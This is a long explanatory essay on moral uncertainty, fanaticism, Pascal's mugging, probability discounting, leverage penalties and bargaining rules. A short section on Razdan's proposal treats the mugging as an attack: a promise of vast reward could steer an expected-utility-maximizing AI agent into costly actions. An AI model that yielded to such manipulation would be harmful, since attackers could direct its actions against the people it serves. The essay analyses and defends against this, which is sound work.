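Ordinary theories can also have stakes this large if they are amplified, so that they rank options the same way but everything matters more. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord give the example of Ursula, who used to think that wrongful acts were ten times as bad as wrongful omissions and now thinks they are equally bad. She may have decided that omissions are worse than she thought, and might feel horror at having let people die. Or she may have decided that acts are less bad, and so blame killers less. Either way, she ends up with the same ranking of options, but everything matters ten times as much on the first view.

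Ursula can at least compare the reasons for the two views. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, considers amplifications that share the original theory's explanations as well as its verdicts. Philosophers test moral theories mainly by asking whether their verdicts and explanations are plausible, so a theory and its amplification do equally well. The amplification also explains just as much and is no more complicated, since it adds no new entities or principles. The only remaining test is intuition about how much morality matters, which Baker thinks is too weak to rule out every amplification. For example, it may be incredibly important to act in ways that one can justify to other people.

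An agent therefore has to decide how quickly its credence should fall as the stakes rise. Suppose it halves its credence with each tenfold amplification. The twentieth amplification has about a millionth of the original theory's credence but contributes 95 trillion times as much to the weighted sum, and the twenty-first contributes five times as much as the twentieth.

This would do no harm if the agent spread its credence over a finite list of amplifications in the same way for every theory, since every theory's weight would grow by the same factor. But if it considered 21 amplifications of the ban and only 20 of utilitarianism, the ban's influence relative to utilitarianism would be about five times as large. If both lists were infinite, both theories' total weights would be infinite.

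### Infinite stakes and paralysis

An absolute ban forbids lying no matter how many lives it would save. A natural way to represent this is to give every lie a value of minus infinity. In an example from MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, Doug is almost certain of utilitarianism and can save ten people with a lie that mildly harms someone. If he has even the slightest credence in the absolute ban, the expected value of lying is minus infinity.

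Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong, so telling the truth has an expected value of minus infinity too. For any option, an agent will have some credence in a theory on which it is infinitely right and some in a theory on which it is infinitely wrong. The option's expected value is then ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. If this holds for every option, the weighted sum can never be used to choose between them. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord concede that this "simply breaks" the rule.

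Jacob Ross suggested that a reasonable person would give such theories zero or infinitesimal credence. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that zero credence means being certain that no evidence could change one's mind. But Doug would have reason to reconsider if all his intellectual peers came to accept the ban after long reflection. The three also think that infinitesimal credence is overconfident, because philosophers such as Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe have, on some readings, held absolutist views.

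Other repairs end the paralysis but let the infinite theories dominate. One is to choose the option with the greatest difference between its probability of an infinite good and its probability of an infinite evil. Baker objects that this rule ignores everything finite. It would rank near-certain extreme suffering above a guaranteed, astronomically good outcome if the suffering came with a slightly better chance of an infinite good.

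Eddy Keming Chen and Daniel Rubio use surreal numbers, in which an infinite quantity ω behaves more like an ordinary number. Half of ω is less than ω, and ω − ω is zero, so expected values are defined again. But a millionth of ω is still greater than any finite number, so the absolute ban would outweigh utilitarianism just as easily.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord also suggest that the absolute ban might only rank options, without implying how much worse one is than another. They note that an agent could then combine it with other theories by a voting rule, and it would not dominate the decision. This does not help with the near-absolute ban, which has an exact exchange rate between lies and lives.

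They also suggest using the badness of a lie, rather than the value of a life, as the unit that utilitarianism and the ban share. On this comparison, the ban makes lives worth almost nothing. They find it less intuitive, but they think Doug should give it some credence. That means giving some credence to an amplification of utilitarianism on which a lie is as bad as it is under the ban and lives matter far more.

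The suggestion also works for the near-absolute ban. Suppose that under utilitarianism a lie is as bad as losing a tenth of a life. Amplifying utilitarianism by 10¹⁰¹ makes the lie as bad as it is under the ban, and the net good of lying to save ten people is then 99 times as large as the badness of the lie under the ban. The agent may therefore lie to save ten people if its credence in the amplified theory is at least a 99th of its credence in the ban. That threshold is about one in a hundred million. This is the intuitive answer, but it depends only on the agent's credences in two theories that it considers almost certainly false, and the version of utilitarianism in which it has nearly all its credence has no influence.

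### Is fanaticism a problem for everyone?

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord mainly give a different reply, which is that fanaticism is a problem for decision theory in general. An agent with no moral doubts might still give some credence to an infinitely good heaven that admits only churchgoers. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes a choice between preventing malaria, which would save a life, and funding speculative research that will almost certainly achieve nothing. If the possible payoff is large enough, expected value theory favors the research. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think whatever solves the problem for uncertainty about facts will probably solve it for uncertainty about morality.

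They add that an agent should not understate a theory's stakes just because they dominate the calculation. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. Until physicists did extensive calculations, this possibility would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value, but that was no reason to think the planet's destruction would matter less if it happened.

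The arithmetic is the same in both kinds of case, but the analogy is weaker in other respects. Physicists could calculate whether the atmosphere would ignite, but no calculation will show whether a lie is as bad as 10¹⁰⁰ deaths. Baker notes that outlandish claims about the world usually explain the evidence worse than ordinary ones, which is not true of amplifications. Teller's hypothesis also required no conversion between units, because the deaths it predicted would have been as bad as any others.

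Makins (2025) points out in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* that expected utility theory usually takes its values from the agent's own preferences. Someone who would not risk everything for a tiny chance of heaven does not value heaven infinitely, and the theory does not require them to. By contrast, an agent that maximizes expected choiceworthiness has to use whatever values the moral theories assign.

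### Baker's objections to three borrowed remedies

Baker tests the reply by asking whether remedies from decision theory still work when the uncertainty is moral. Some decision theorists hold that a rational agent's utility function must be bounded, meaning that there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. A low enough limit would protect an agent from enormous and infinite stakes. But the agent cannot impose a limit on a moral theory that has none, such as total utilitarianism. Baker finds the lack of a limit plausible, citing Bradley Monton's remark that one can always imagine a decision benefiting more orphans, each of whom would matter as much as those already counted. A bounded rival to total utilitarianism could be devised, but an agent with any credence in the unbounded original would still be vulnerable.

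A defender might argue that a moral theory's values are the utilities it would be fitting for an agent to adopt, so if rational utilities are bounded, moral values must be too. Baker replies that it seems rational to value each extra happy day of life as much as the last, and to take risks accordingly. An agent therefore can't be certain that rational utilities are bounded.

The agent could instead accept the theories' values but be cautious about pursuing them. In Lara Buchak's theory of risk, a cautious agent gives less weight to the probability of doing better than the worst outcome, for instance by squaring it. This reduces the appeal of improbable gains. But unless the adjustment reduces some probabilities to zero, a theory with large enough stakes will still determine the agent's choices. Baker thinks ignoring small probabilities has serious problems of its own.

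Caution also strengthens the ban on lying, because the ban's stakes are losses. Squaring the 99.9999% probability that the ban is false lowers it to about 99.9998%, which raises the number of lives needed to justify a lie from 10⁹⁴ to about 2 × 10⁹⁴. Baker acknowledges in a footnote that, to resist the ban, the agent would have to be more willing to risk a terrible wrong.

Baker takes more seriously a version that converts moral value into utility with a curve that flattens out. His example is

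*U*(*x*) = 100 · tanh(*x*/100)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which lies between −1 and 1, so utility stays between −100 and 100. The table applies the curve to a choice between two options, with 99.999% credence in a moderate theory and 0.001% in a fanatical one.

| Option | Value on the moderate theory | Value on the fanatical theory | Weighted sum of values | Weighted sum of utilities |
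|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 5 | 10.0 | 9.97 |
| Second | 5 | 1,000,000 | 15.0 | 5.00 |

The agent now chooses the first option, as the moderate theory recommends. The same curve gives a lie a utility of −100 at worst if the ban is true, so the ban's weighted loss is only 0.0001, and the agent can lie to save one person.

But the curve also nearly erases differences that should matter. Suppose one theory favors an option by 100,000 and has 49% credence, while another favors the alternative by 10,000 and has 51%. After the conversion, both differences are almost exactly 100, so the agent follows the second theory. Baker thinks it should follow the first, because the stakes are ten times as large and the credences are nearly equal. A higher limit would change the answer here, but the same problem would arise with larger stakes.

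Baker also objects that an agent unsure about morality should be unsure whether to use such a curve. Suppose it has 99% credence in the curve and 1% in the plain weighted sum. Lying to save everyone alive is better by about 100 units of utility under the curve, but worse by about 10⁹⁴ lives under the plain sum. If the agent weighed the two rules by their stakes, the plain sum would outweigh the curve and the near-absolute ban on lying would return.

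Baker admits that nobody has an accepted way to weigh decision rules against each other, and doing so would require another common scale. But he argues that defenders of the curve need a reason to ignore the rule with the higher stakes. They could say that an agent ought to follow the correct decision theory despite any doubts about it, and Baker leaves this possibility open.

The remaining remedy is to leave out theories that the agent knows to be false, even if it still has some credence in them. For example, one might claim to know that a stranger who promises astronomical rewards has no godlike powers. But Baker doubts that anyone knows that all high-stakes moral theories are false. His examples of such theories are absolute prohibitions, views on which the effects of our choices on countless future people outweigh almost everything else, and amplifications.

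For amplifications, Baker adds an argument about what knowledge requires. If someone glances at a hall containing exactly 50 people and judges that it holds at least 50, they don't know this, because they would have judged the same if there had been 49. Similarly, someone who rejects an amplification for being just large enough to count as fanatical would probably also have rejected one slightly too small to count. This argument seems weaker than the first. It concerns only borderline cases, and an exchange rate of 10¹⁰⁰ lives per lie is not close to any plausible border. The smaller amplification might also be false for some other reason, so rejecting it need not be a mistake.

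Even without that argument, Baker has shown that a remedy for uncertainty about facts may not work for uncertainty about morality. He also points out that some other approaches to moral uncertainty avoid the problem, such as following the most probable theory or letting theories bargain. That makes it less reassuring to reply that everyone has this problem. Baker also considers accepting fanaticism, but then searching for theories with ever greater infinite stakes would become a top priority, and the search would lead from philosophy into comparative religion and mysticism.

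### Peter Singer and the Dude

Normalization prevents the high-stakes theory from dominating. When the only options are lying and telling the truth, the 10¹⁰⁰ cancels and the agent may lie, as Sophie could under a narrow rule. Baker argues that this makes the agent insensitive to real differences in stakes. He imagines someone with equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and in Dudeism, a self-styled religion based on the film *The Big Lebowski*, whose main teaching is that life is short and complicated, so one should take it easy. It seems clear that this person should devote much more effort to helping others than to bowling and drinking white Russians, but equal say gives the two views the same influence.

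Suppose an evening spent helping others is 100 units better than an evening of bowling on Singer's view, while bowling is 1 unit better on Dudeism. On these scales, a person should go bowling only if their credence in Dudeism is above 99%. After normalization over the two options, a credence above 50% is enough.

Baker's claim that normalization removes all sensitivity to stakes is too strong. A broad rule, which measures spread across many decisions, lets Singer's view count for more when lives are at risk than when little depends on the choice. But it still cannot reflect that morality is more serious on Singer's view than on Dudeism. Defenders of variance normalization could reply that they recommend it only for theories that cannot be compared, and that these two can be. But the agent would then return to the theories' own scales, where the ban on lying can dominate the decision.

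Makins describes sensitivity to stakes and vulnerability to takeover as inseparable. If a theory's influence grows without limit as its stakes grow, then however small the agent's credence in it, as long as it is above zero, high enough stakes will make up for it. If its influence has a limit, the agent will treat some very different stakes as nearly equal.

Szabo and colleagues look for a compromise in the *trimmed mean*. For each option, this rule drops the theories that give it the lowest and highest values, up to a fixed share of the total credence at each end, and adds up the rest. With a share of 10%, the rule excludes the ban on lying, and the agent can save the eight billion. They prove that theories whose total credence is at most the trimmed share cannot systematically dominate the decision, but that theories with more than that share still can. A high-stakes theory might therefore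 have no influence at 10% credence and determine the decision at 11%.

Trimming can also exclude risks that people have good reason to avoid. Makins gives the example of someone who thinks eating meat is probably acceptable but might be a severe wrong, so giving up a slightly tastier meal seems a sensible precaution. If this person's credence that it is a severe wrong is 5%, a 10% trim will remove the concern however severe the wrong would be. As the trim approaches 50%, the rule becomes the weighted median, which is never fanatical but ignores every other theory once one has more than half the credence. Szabo and colleagues favor a moderate trim but leave its size to future work.

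### Using the agent's own desires

Makins offers a way out of the same dilemma, though without discussing Baker. The agent asks how much it would want an option if a theory were true, rather than how much value the theory assigns to the option. It then weights the answers by its credences in the theories. Makins argues that these answers are already on a common scale because they all measure the strength of one agent's desires.

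Suppose that, if the ban were true, the agent would want to avoid lying as much as it now wants to save 1,000 lives. The ban then makes lying worse by only a thousandth of a life in expectation, so the agent can lie to save one person. The agent may still care more about avoiding a grave wrong than a minor one, so the stakes matter, but it does not have to accept the figure of 10¹⁰⁰.

This works because Makins takes the question to be how agents can best achieve their own ends. Rationality in that sense does not require anyone to care about morality as much as a theory demands. Two agents with the same credences can therefore make different choices, though others may still criticize either of them on moral grounds. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord address a conscientious agent, who always prefers doing right to doing wrong. If such an agent's desires also weighed lies against deaths as the ban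 does whenever it supposed the ban to be true, it would still have to let everyone die rather than lie. Makins accepts that takeover can happen in such cases but finds it less objectionable, because the extreme stakes would then reflect the agent's own desires.

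## Pascal's mugger: ignoring or penalizing small probabilities of vast value

A factual claim can dominate an agent's decisions just as the moral ban on lying did. The best-known example is Pascal's mugging, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, each extra arrow means repeating the previous operation, so 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷ or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high. The threat is almost certainly a lie, but an ordinary small probability is not nearly small enough to cancel a number this large.

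In a later version, *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), the mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers Pascal extra happy days of life in exchange for his wallet. Pascal values each happy day as much as the last, without limit, and the 10 livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him. He thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise he makes. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would therefore have an expected value of one day, the same as the wallet. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion, which gives Pascal an expected gain of 99 days after subtracting the value of the wallet, and Pascal hands the wallet over.

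Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal has a better defense. He puts the chance of getting back ten times his money at one in 1,000, but when the mugger offers 2,000 times as much, he replies that this is far less likely. If his probability always fell at least as fast as the promised amount grew, no promise could tempt him. He loses this defense when he accepts a single probability for every promise.

In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky argues that the opposite possibility, that paying will cause the deaths, does not cancel out the threat. Nothing makes the two probabilities exactly equal, and the mugger's words make one slightly higher. With stakes this large, even a tiny difference determines which action has higher expected utility. Yudkowsky was mainly concerned about AI. A person would dismiss the mugger as absurd, but a program that maximizes expected utility has no separate sense of absurdity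 to check its answer against.

### Why the promise can outgrow the probability

A common way to assign probabilities before seeing evidence is to favor simple hypotheses. In Solomonoff induction, a hypothesis whose shortest computer program is *L* bits long gets a prior probability of about 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves it. A 20-bit hypothesis has a prior of about one in a million.

This would deal with a mugger who offered to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives if describing the mugger's world took more than 332 bits, since 2³³² is about 10¹⁰⁰. But the mugger could offer to save a googolplex of lives, which is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰. The description would then need more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits to cancel the offer, yet a very short program can compute the number. If the whole story took 1,000 bits, its prior probability would be about 10⁻³⁰¹, and multiplying a googolplex by that barely reduces it. Yudkowsky therefore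 thinks Bostrom's numbers are too small to show the real problem. He would readily assign a probability below one in 10¹⁸ to a random stranger having such powers.

Peter de Blanc proved that the difficulty arises even without a mugger. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), de Blanc considers an agent that enters a number into an unknown machine and cares about the number that comes out. The agent gives some probability to every computable rule that fits what it has seen, and a computable function sets a positive lower limit on each of those probabilities. If the agent's utility function is computable and unbounded, the expected utility of any input it has not yet tried is undefined.

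The proof compares two rates of growth. Let *B*(*n*) be the largest output that any of the first *n* programs gives for the new input, leaving out programs that never finish. No computable function stays above *B* forever. For each record-setting program, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis that fits all the agent's evidence and whose utility is at least as large in size as that program's output. One divided by the lower limit on the hypothesis's probability is a computable quantity, so *B* exceeds it infinitely often. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore satisfy

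|utility| ≥ 1 / probability, so that |probability × utility| ≥ 1

The expected utility sum cannot converge if infinitely many hypotheses each contribute a term of size 1 or more. More evidence does not help, because infinitely many such hypotheses still fit any finite set of observations.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), also by de Blanc, extends the result to agents that act over time. It mentions four ways to avoid the result: a bounded utility function, a smaller set of hypotheses, a utility function that no program can compute, or one that depends on something other than what the agent perceives. Most value hypotheses are of the last kind, since people care about their families and not only about seeing them. This puts them outside the theorem but doesn't guarantee that their expected utilities are finite.

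### Undefined values without a mugger

Wilkinson (2026) argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that an agent could face the same breakdown when thinking about the ordinary future. The simplest illustration is the *Pasadena game*. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss *n*, the payoff is 2ⁿ/*n*, which is a gain if *n* is odd and a loss if *n* is even. Since the probability is 1/2ⁿ, the contributions to the expected value are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. Their sum approaches 0.69 if they are added in that order, but adding them in a different order can give any total.

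Wilkinson's model of the distant future has a similar problem. In the model, life spreads into isolated clusters, each at least as likely to found a new cluster as to die out, and the average year in a cluster may be good or bad. Extreme totals are so probable that the good outcomes contribute an infinite positive amount to the expected value and the bad ones an infinite negative amount. An agent who gives the model any credence above zero, even alongside other models, therefore cannot assign an expected value to any option. The agent cannot even conclude that two breakfast cereals with identical consequences are equally good.

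Wilkinson shows that an agent can still compare such options without becoming averse to risk. The agent cuts the same small share of probability off both ends of the distribution, takes the expected value of the rest, and finds the limit as the share shrinks to zero. A distribution symmetric around zero then has a value of zero. But the method is still fanatical, because if good futures are more likely than equally extreme bad ones, any increase in the probability of survival, however small, is better than any finite benefit to people now.

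### Ignoring small probabilities

The most direct remedy is *probability discounting*, which treats any probability below some threshold as zero. With a threshold of one in a quadrillion, Pascal would ignore the mugger's offer. Bradley Monton, whose remark about orphans counts against limiting value, defends this rule instead. He argues that in cases like the mugging, people who maximize expected utility end up needlessly poor. He calls the rule Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed neglecting very improbable cases.

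The simple version of the rule depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. A 1% risk of extinction per century is a risk of about one in five billion per minute, so an agent who ignores probabilities below one in a billion would ignore the risk per minute but not the risk per century. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, add that a year of happy life could count as one outcome or as a trillion slightly different ones, each improbable enough to ignore. If the payoff is a number drawn at random between 0 and 1, each exact payoff has probability zero, so the rule ignores them all.

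Barrington (2022) notes in *Deontological decision theory* that the rule also makes the agent indifferent among the risks it ignores, even when one is much less likely than another, or equally likely but far worse.

Small risks can also add up. Suppose a driver ignores any risk below one in a million, and can save a minute by taking a route with a one-in-two-million chance of killing someone. The driver will take that route every time, and after two million trips there is a 63% chance that someone has died. Considering all the trips together would avoid this, but the driver would then need a rule for which choices to group. Yoaav Isaacs has argued that a discounter who also respects dominance (preferring an option that is better whatever happens) can end up accepting arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily small rewards.

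Petra Kosonen has shown that discounters can also lose money through a series of trades. Suppose the threshold is again one in a million. An agent holds a ticket for two draws. It has a one-in-100 chance of winning the first, and winning gives it a one-in-100,000 chance of saving ten million lives in the second. The overall probability is one in ten million, so the agent ignores it and pays a penny to exchange the ticket for one that saves a single life if it wins the first draw. If it wins, the original ticket now has a probability of success above the threshold and would save 100 lives in expectation, so the agent pays another penny to switch back. It then has its original ticket but is two pennies poorer. If it loses the first draw, it has lost a penny and gained nothing.

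Beckstead and Thomas answer the first objection with *tail discounting*. The agent ranks each option's outcomes from worst to best and ignores those at each end whose combined probability is below the threshold, except to break ties. Splitting a happy year into a trillion versions no longer matters, because the versions' probabilities add up. But improving 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than improving one life with a probability just above it. And an agent with a threshold of 0.00001 will still give up any sure benefit for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough one.

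In *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, Cibinel (2023) points out that some lotteries consist entirely of improbable outcomes that nobody should ignore, so anyone who discounts small probabilities needs a procedure for distinguishing these lotteries from cases like the mugging. Cibinel argues that any such procedure either produces fanatical choices or makes the agent's preferences cyclic, even if the probability threshold varies with the situation.

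Discounting small probabilities also restrains aggregative hypotheses less than one might expect. In *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen argues that someone who ignores tiny probabilities should still give great weight to the far future.

### A threshold for AI agents

In *Bounding the Long Tail*, Razdan treats the mugging as an attack and proposes building a threshold into AI agents. Suppose an action would leave the agent worse off by *C*, and an attacker promises a reward *R* for doing it. An agent that gives the promise a probability *p* will comply whenever *pR* is greater than *C*. The attacker loses nothing by making the promise, and can therefore choose what the agent does.

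Razdan proposes that the agent ignore every outcome less probable than a serious failure of its own reasoning, such as faulty hardware, corrupted software or successful deception. For a well-built system, the probability of such a failure might be one in ten billion. Razdan argues that evidence for anything less likely than a malfunction is better explained by a malfunction. Razdan also recommends limiting utility where the agent's goal allows it and tracking how often other parties make deceptive offers.

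Tying the threshold to reliability makes it less arbitrary, but the argument for this threshold would also rule out some justified beliefs. An exact sequence of 100 coin tosses has a prior probability of about one in 10³⁰, yet an agent that watches the tosses should believe what it saw. A malfunction could have produced that observation, but it could also have produced countless others, so this particular one is very unlikely given a malfunction.

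The threshold also stops only some attacks. If the agent gives a promise a probability of one in a billion, the attacker has to promise more than a billion times the cost. And small risks add up over many decisions, as they did for the driver. If copies of an agent make a trillion decisions, each with a one-in-20-billion chance of killing someone, they will kill 50 people on average while ignoring the risk every time. Razdan's proposal contains no experiments, so its effect on an agent's ordinary decisions is unknown.

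### Penalizing leverage

A *leverage penalty* lowers the agent's prior probability that it can affect many people, whereas discounting changes only how the agent uses its probabilities. Robin Hanson's suggested reason for the penalty is that few people can be in such a position.

Yudkowsky makes this precise with a counting argument. Suppose that at most ten people can share sole responsibility for any event, and that at most ten events can settle any one person's fate. Among *N* people, there are then at most 100*N* ways for someone to be responsible for someone's fate. A person responsible for all *N* fates accounts for *N* of these, so there can be at most 100 such people. The prior probability that a randomly chosen agent is one of them is therefore at most 100/*N*. Multiplying this probability by the *N* people at stake gives an expected number affected of at most 100, however many people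 the mugger mentions.

This still allows people to believe that they can affect a vast future. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable universe could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life and that the hundred billion humans who have ever lived share responsibility for it. The prior probability of being among them is about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence. Anyone who looks around a room on Earth quickly gets far more than that, provided almost nobody elsewhere has the same experiences.

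If a googolplex of lives are at stake, however, no human could receive enough evidence. Yudkowsky imagines the mugger tearing open the sky to reveal a console with a button that will save them. The agent may come to believe in the mugger's powers, but it must still deny that it can help so many people. Worse, a physicist might discover simple equations that explain all the data on dark energy and also imply that our descendants could create a googolplex of people. The agent would have to reject the equations because of what they imply about its own importance.

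Yudkowsky found that the agent may still act sensibly. If the mugger is a billion times as likely to open the sky when he is honest as when he is lying, seeing him do it raises the probability that he is honest from 1/*N* to a billion divided by *N*. Paying five dollars then saves a billion lives in expectation, so the agent pays. Its willingness to pay depends on the strength of the evidence, not the size of the promise. Yudkowsky remained uneasy about an agent that pays while almost perfectly certain that paying is useless. The physicist's case is more troubling, because an agent that rejects good physics will make mistakes about many other things.

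The leverage penalty is also insufficient by itself. If the agent gives probability 1/*N* to saving *N* people, 1/(*N* + 1) to saving *N* + 1, and so on, each possibility adds one expected life and the total is infinite. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the penalty for complexity. He called this his best idea so far, but he also called the problem "wide-open".

### The devil's 50,000 offers

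A leverage penalty cannot help when the agent already knows the probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas describe someone on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that is worth ten times as many years but is 0.1% less likely to work. He then keeps repeating the offer.

| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
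|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | About 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

Each trade looks like an improvement, but together they exchange a certain year for almost certain death. Beckstead and Thomas generalize this into a choice between three kinds of theory:

- A *reckless* theory accepts that, for any sure benefit and any probability, however small, some larger benefit at that probability is better.
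- A *timid* theory holds that at some point even a tiny reduction in probability outweighs any increase in the benefit.
- An *intransitive* theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

Bounded utility and tail discounting are both timid. Suppose ten billion happy years are already close to the limit on utility. Then a fair coin toss that gives ten billion happy years on heads and one hour of misery on tails can be better than one that gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and two hours of misery on tails. With bounded utility, the better choice can also depend on what happened long ago. If history has almost certainly been wonderful, the world is almost certainly close to the limit, and a benefit to everyone alive would then add almost nothing. It may be better to choose a benefit to a few people that materializes only if a far-fetched conspiracy has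 concealed a terrible past, because in that case the world would still be well below the limit.

Recklessness has problems of its own. It allows a gamble to be better than every payoff it could produce, as in the St. Petersburg game, which pays 2ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ. A reckless agent also prefers any chance of an infinite benefit to any finite benefit for sure. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* objects that such an agent would have to spend its time looking for tiny differences in the probability of infinite value, because it would be suspiciously convenient if those differences always canceled out.

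Beckstead and Thomas regard all three options as unpalatable. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues for accepting the long shots. Someone who rejects them must give up transitivity or the modest idea that a large enough gain can compensate for a slightly lower probability. Their choices may also depend on how well life went in ancient civilizations that they cannot affect. They may even know that learning more about such a civilization would reverse their choice, whatever they learned. These are strong reasons to doubt that any remedy is without drawbacks, but they support fanaticism only if its consequences are easier to accept. They also don't settle which probabilities the agent should have, so someone can accept Wilkinson's conclusion and still think the mugger's promise deserves a probability far below one in *N*.

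### Applying the remedies to value hypotheses

An agent could ignore any value hypothesis whose credence falls below a threshold. But a threshold of one in a billion would not exclude the near-absolute ban on lying, which had a credence of one in a million. A threshold also makes the division problem worse. Suppose an agent has 1% credence in the total view and spreads it evenly over 20 million amplifications, each with its own multiplier *k*. Each amplification has a credence of one in two billion, so the agent ignores them all and gives the total view no weight. Since *k* can be any positive number, nothing limits how finely the agent could divide its credence.

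Tail discounting avoids this by adding up credence, and for value hypotheses it is close to the trimmed mean that Szabo and colleagues favor. It needs a common scale first, because the agent has to know which values are extreme. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if an agent is unsure whether to discount at all and handles this uncertainty with expected utility theory, any credence in a reckless theory will make it reckless too. Baker raised a similar objection to flattening the value curve.

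The leverage argument fails against the ban on lying for a different reason. The mugger tells Pascal that he is in a position almost nobody can occupy, but the ban implies that every lie by anyone is as bad as 10¹⁰⁰ deaths. If the ban is true, Pascal is no more important than anyone else, so the rarity of important positions gives him no reason to doubt it. The same is true of amplifications, which multiply the importance of everybody's choices equally.

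The argument still applies to the factual part of a hypothesis's stakes. On the total view, an agent's choice matters enormously only if it can affect an enormous number of people, which should have a low prior probability. But ordinary evidence can overcome that low prior, as it did for Earth's inhabitants. A factory AI that has gained control of a million tons of steel can confirm this by weighing the steel. After that, the leverage penalty does not limit the influence of a hypothesis on which each ton made into staples is hugely valuable.

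Yudkowsky's combined penalty does not ensure convergence here either. It lowers the prior probability of affecting *N* people in proportion to *N*, but a hypothesis can also assign each person *k* times as much value. Even a *k* as large as 3↑↑↑3 takes few bits to describe, so it reduces the prior very little, and expected value can still diverge.

### How fast credence in amplifications must fall

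The remaining option is to choose a prior over *k* directly. Suppose that *k* is at least 1 and that its probability density is proportional to *k*⁻ᵃ. The density that integrates to 1 is (*a* − 1)*k*⁻ᵃ, so the expected multiplier is

E[*k*] = ∫ *k* · (*a* − 1)*k*⁻ᵃ d*k* = (*a* − 1) / (*a* − 2)

where the integral runs from 1 to infinity. The result holds only if *a* is greater than 2. Otherwise the expected multiplier is infinite.

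| *a* | Expected *k*, ignoring values above a million | Expected *k*, ignoring values above a trillion | Expected *k* with no cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1,000 | 1 million | Infinite |
| 2 | 14 | 28 | Infinite |
| 2.1 | 8.2 | 10.3 | 11 |
| 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

So credence must fall by more than a factor of ten with each tenfold amplification. The earlier agent only halved its credence each time, which corresponds to an *a* of about 1.3.

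It is hard to find an independent reason for *a* to be above 2. Favoring simplicity does not provide one, because huge numbers can be simple. Complete ignorance about the scale suggests giving every factor of ten the same probability, which makes *a* equal to 1. Even if something like the leverage argument applied, so that the probability of everything mattering at least *k* times as much was 1/*k*, *a* would be exactly 2, which is still too low.

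When the hypotheses are about what a person wants, the person's mistakes can limit how much the agent amplifies a utility function, as they did for the robot learning from imperfect choices. The agent has no comparable evidence about how much morality matters, so it can rely only on its intuitions.

One way to describe uncertainty about the multiplier *k* is with a bell curve over its logarithm, centered on a multiplier of 1. The expected multiplier is always finite, but it depends heavily on the width of the curve. It is about 14 if the standard deviation is one factor of ten, about 40,000 if it is two, and about 23 billion if it is three. Few people could say with any confidence which width describes their uncertainty.

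Yudkowsky argues for the leverage penalty partly because an agent cannot make decisions without a finite expected multiplier. This is a reason to want such a prior, but it is not evidence that large amplifications are false. It also does not determine *a*, even though increasing *a* from 2.1 to 3 cuts the expected multiplier from 11 to 2.

Fallenstein and Stiennon's result implies that the prior over *k* affects the agent's choices only through the product of each hypothesis's credence and its expected multiplier. Choosing how fast the prior falls is therefore an indirect way of choosing the scale.

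## Dividing a budget: bargaining and voting rules that ignore scale

Choosing a prior over amplifications is one way to choose a scale. A *scale-invariant rule* doesn't need one, because multiplying a hypothesis's utility function by a positive number doesn't change what the rule chooses. Several such rules come from bargaining and voting, since people can make a deal or vote without first measuring whose preferences are stronger.

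Suppose an agent has a budget of 100 to divide between two causes. One value hypothesis, with credence 0.9, values each unit spent on the first cause at 1 and nothing else. The other, with credence 0.1, values each unit spent on the second cause at 1 and nothing else. If the agent gives *x* to the first cause, the weighted sum is

0.9*x* + 0.1(100 − *x*) = 10 + 0.8*x*

so the first cause gets everything. If someone multiplies the second hypothesis's function by 1,000, the sum becomes

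0.9*x* + 100(100 − *x*) = 10,000 − 99.1*x*

and the second cause gets everything.

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that two bargainers should choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply this idea to moral theories, raising each theory's gain to the power of the agent's credence in it. If neither cause gets anything without an agreement, the product is

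*x*⁰·⁹ × (100 − *x*)⁰·¹

This is largest where its logarithm, 0.9 log *x* + 0.1 log(100 − *x*), is largest. Setting the slope to zero gives

0.9/*x* = 0.1/(100 − *x*), so *x* = 90

The agent gives 90 to the first cause and 10 to the second. Multiplying the second function by 1,000 multiplies the product for every possible split by 1,000⁰·¹, or about 2, so the best split is still 90 and 10.

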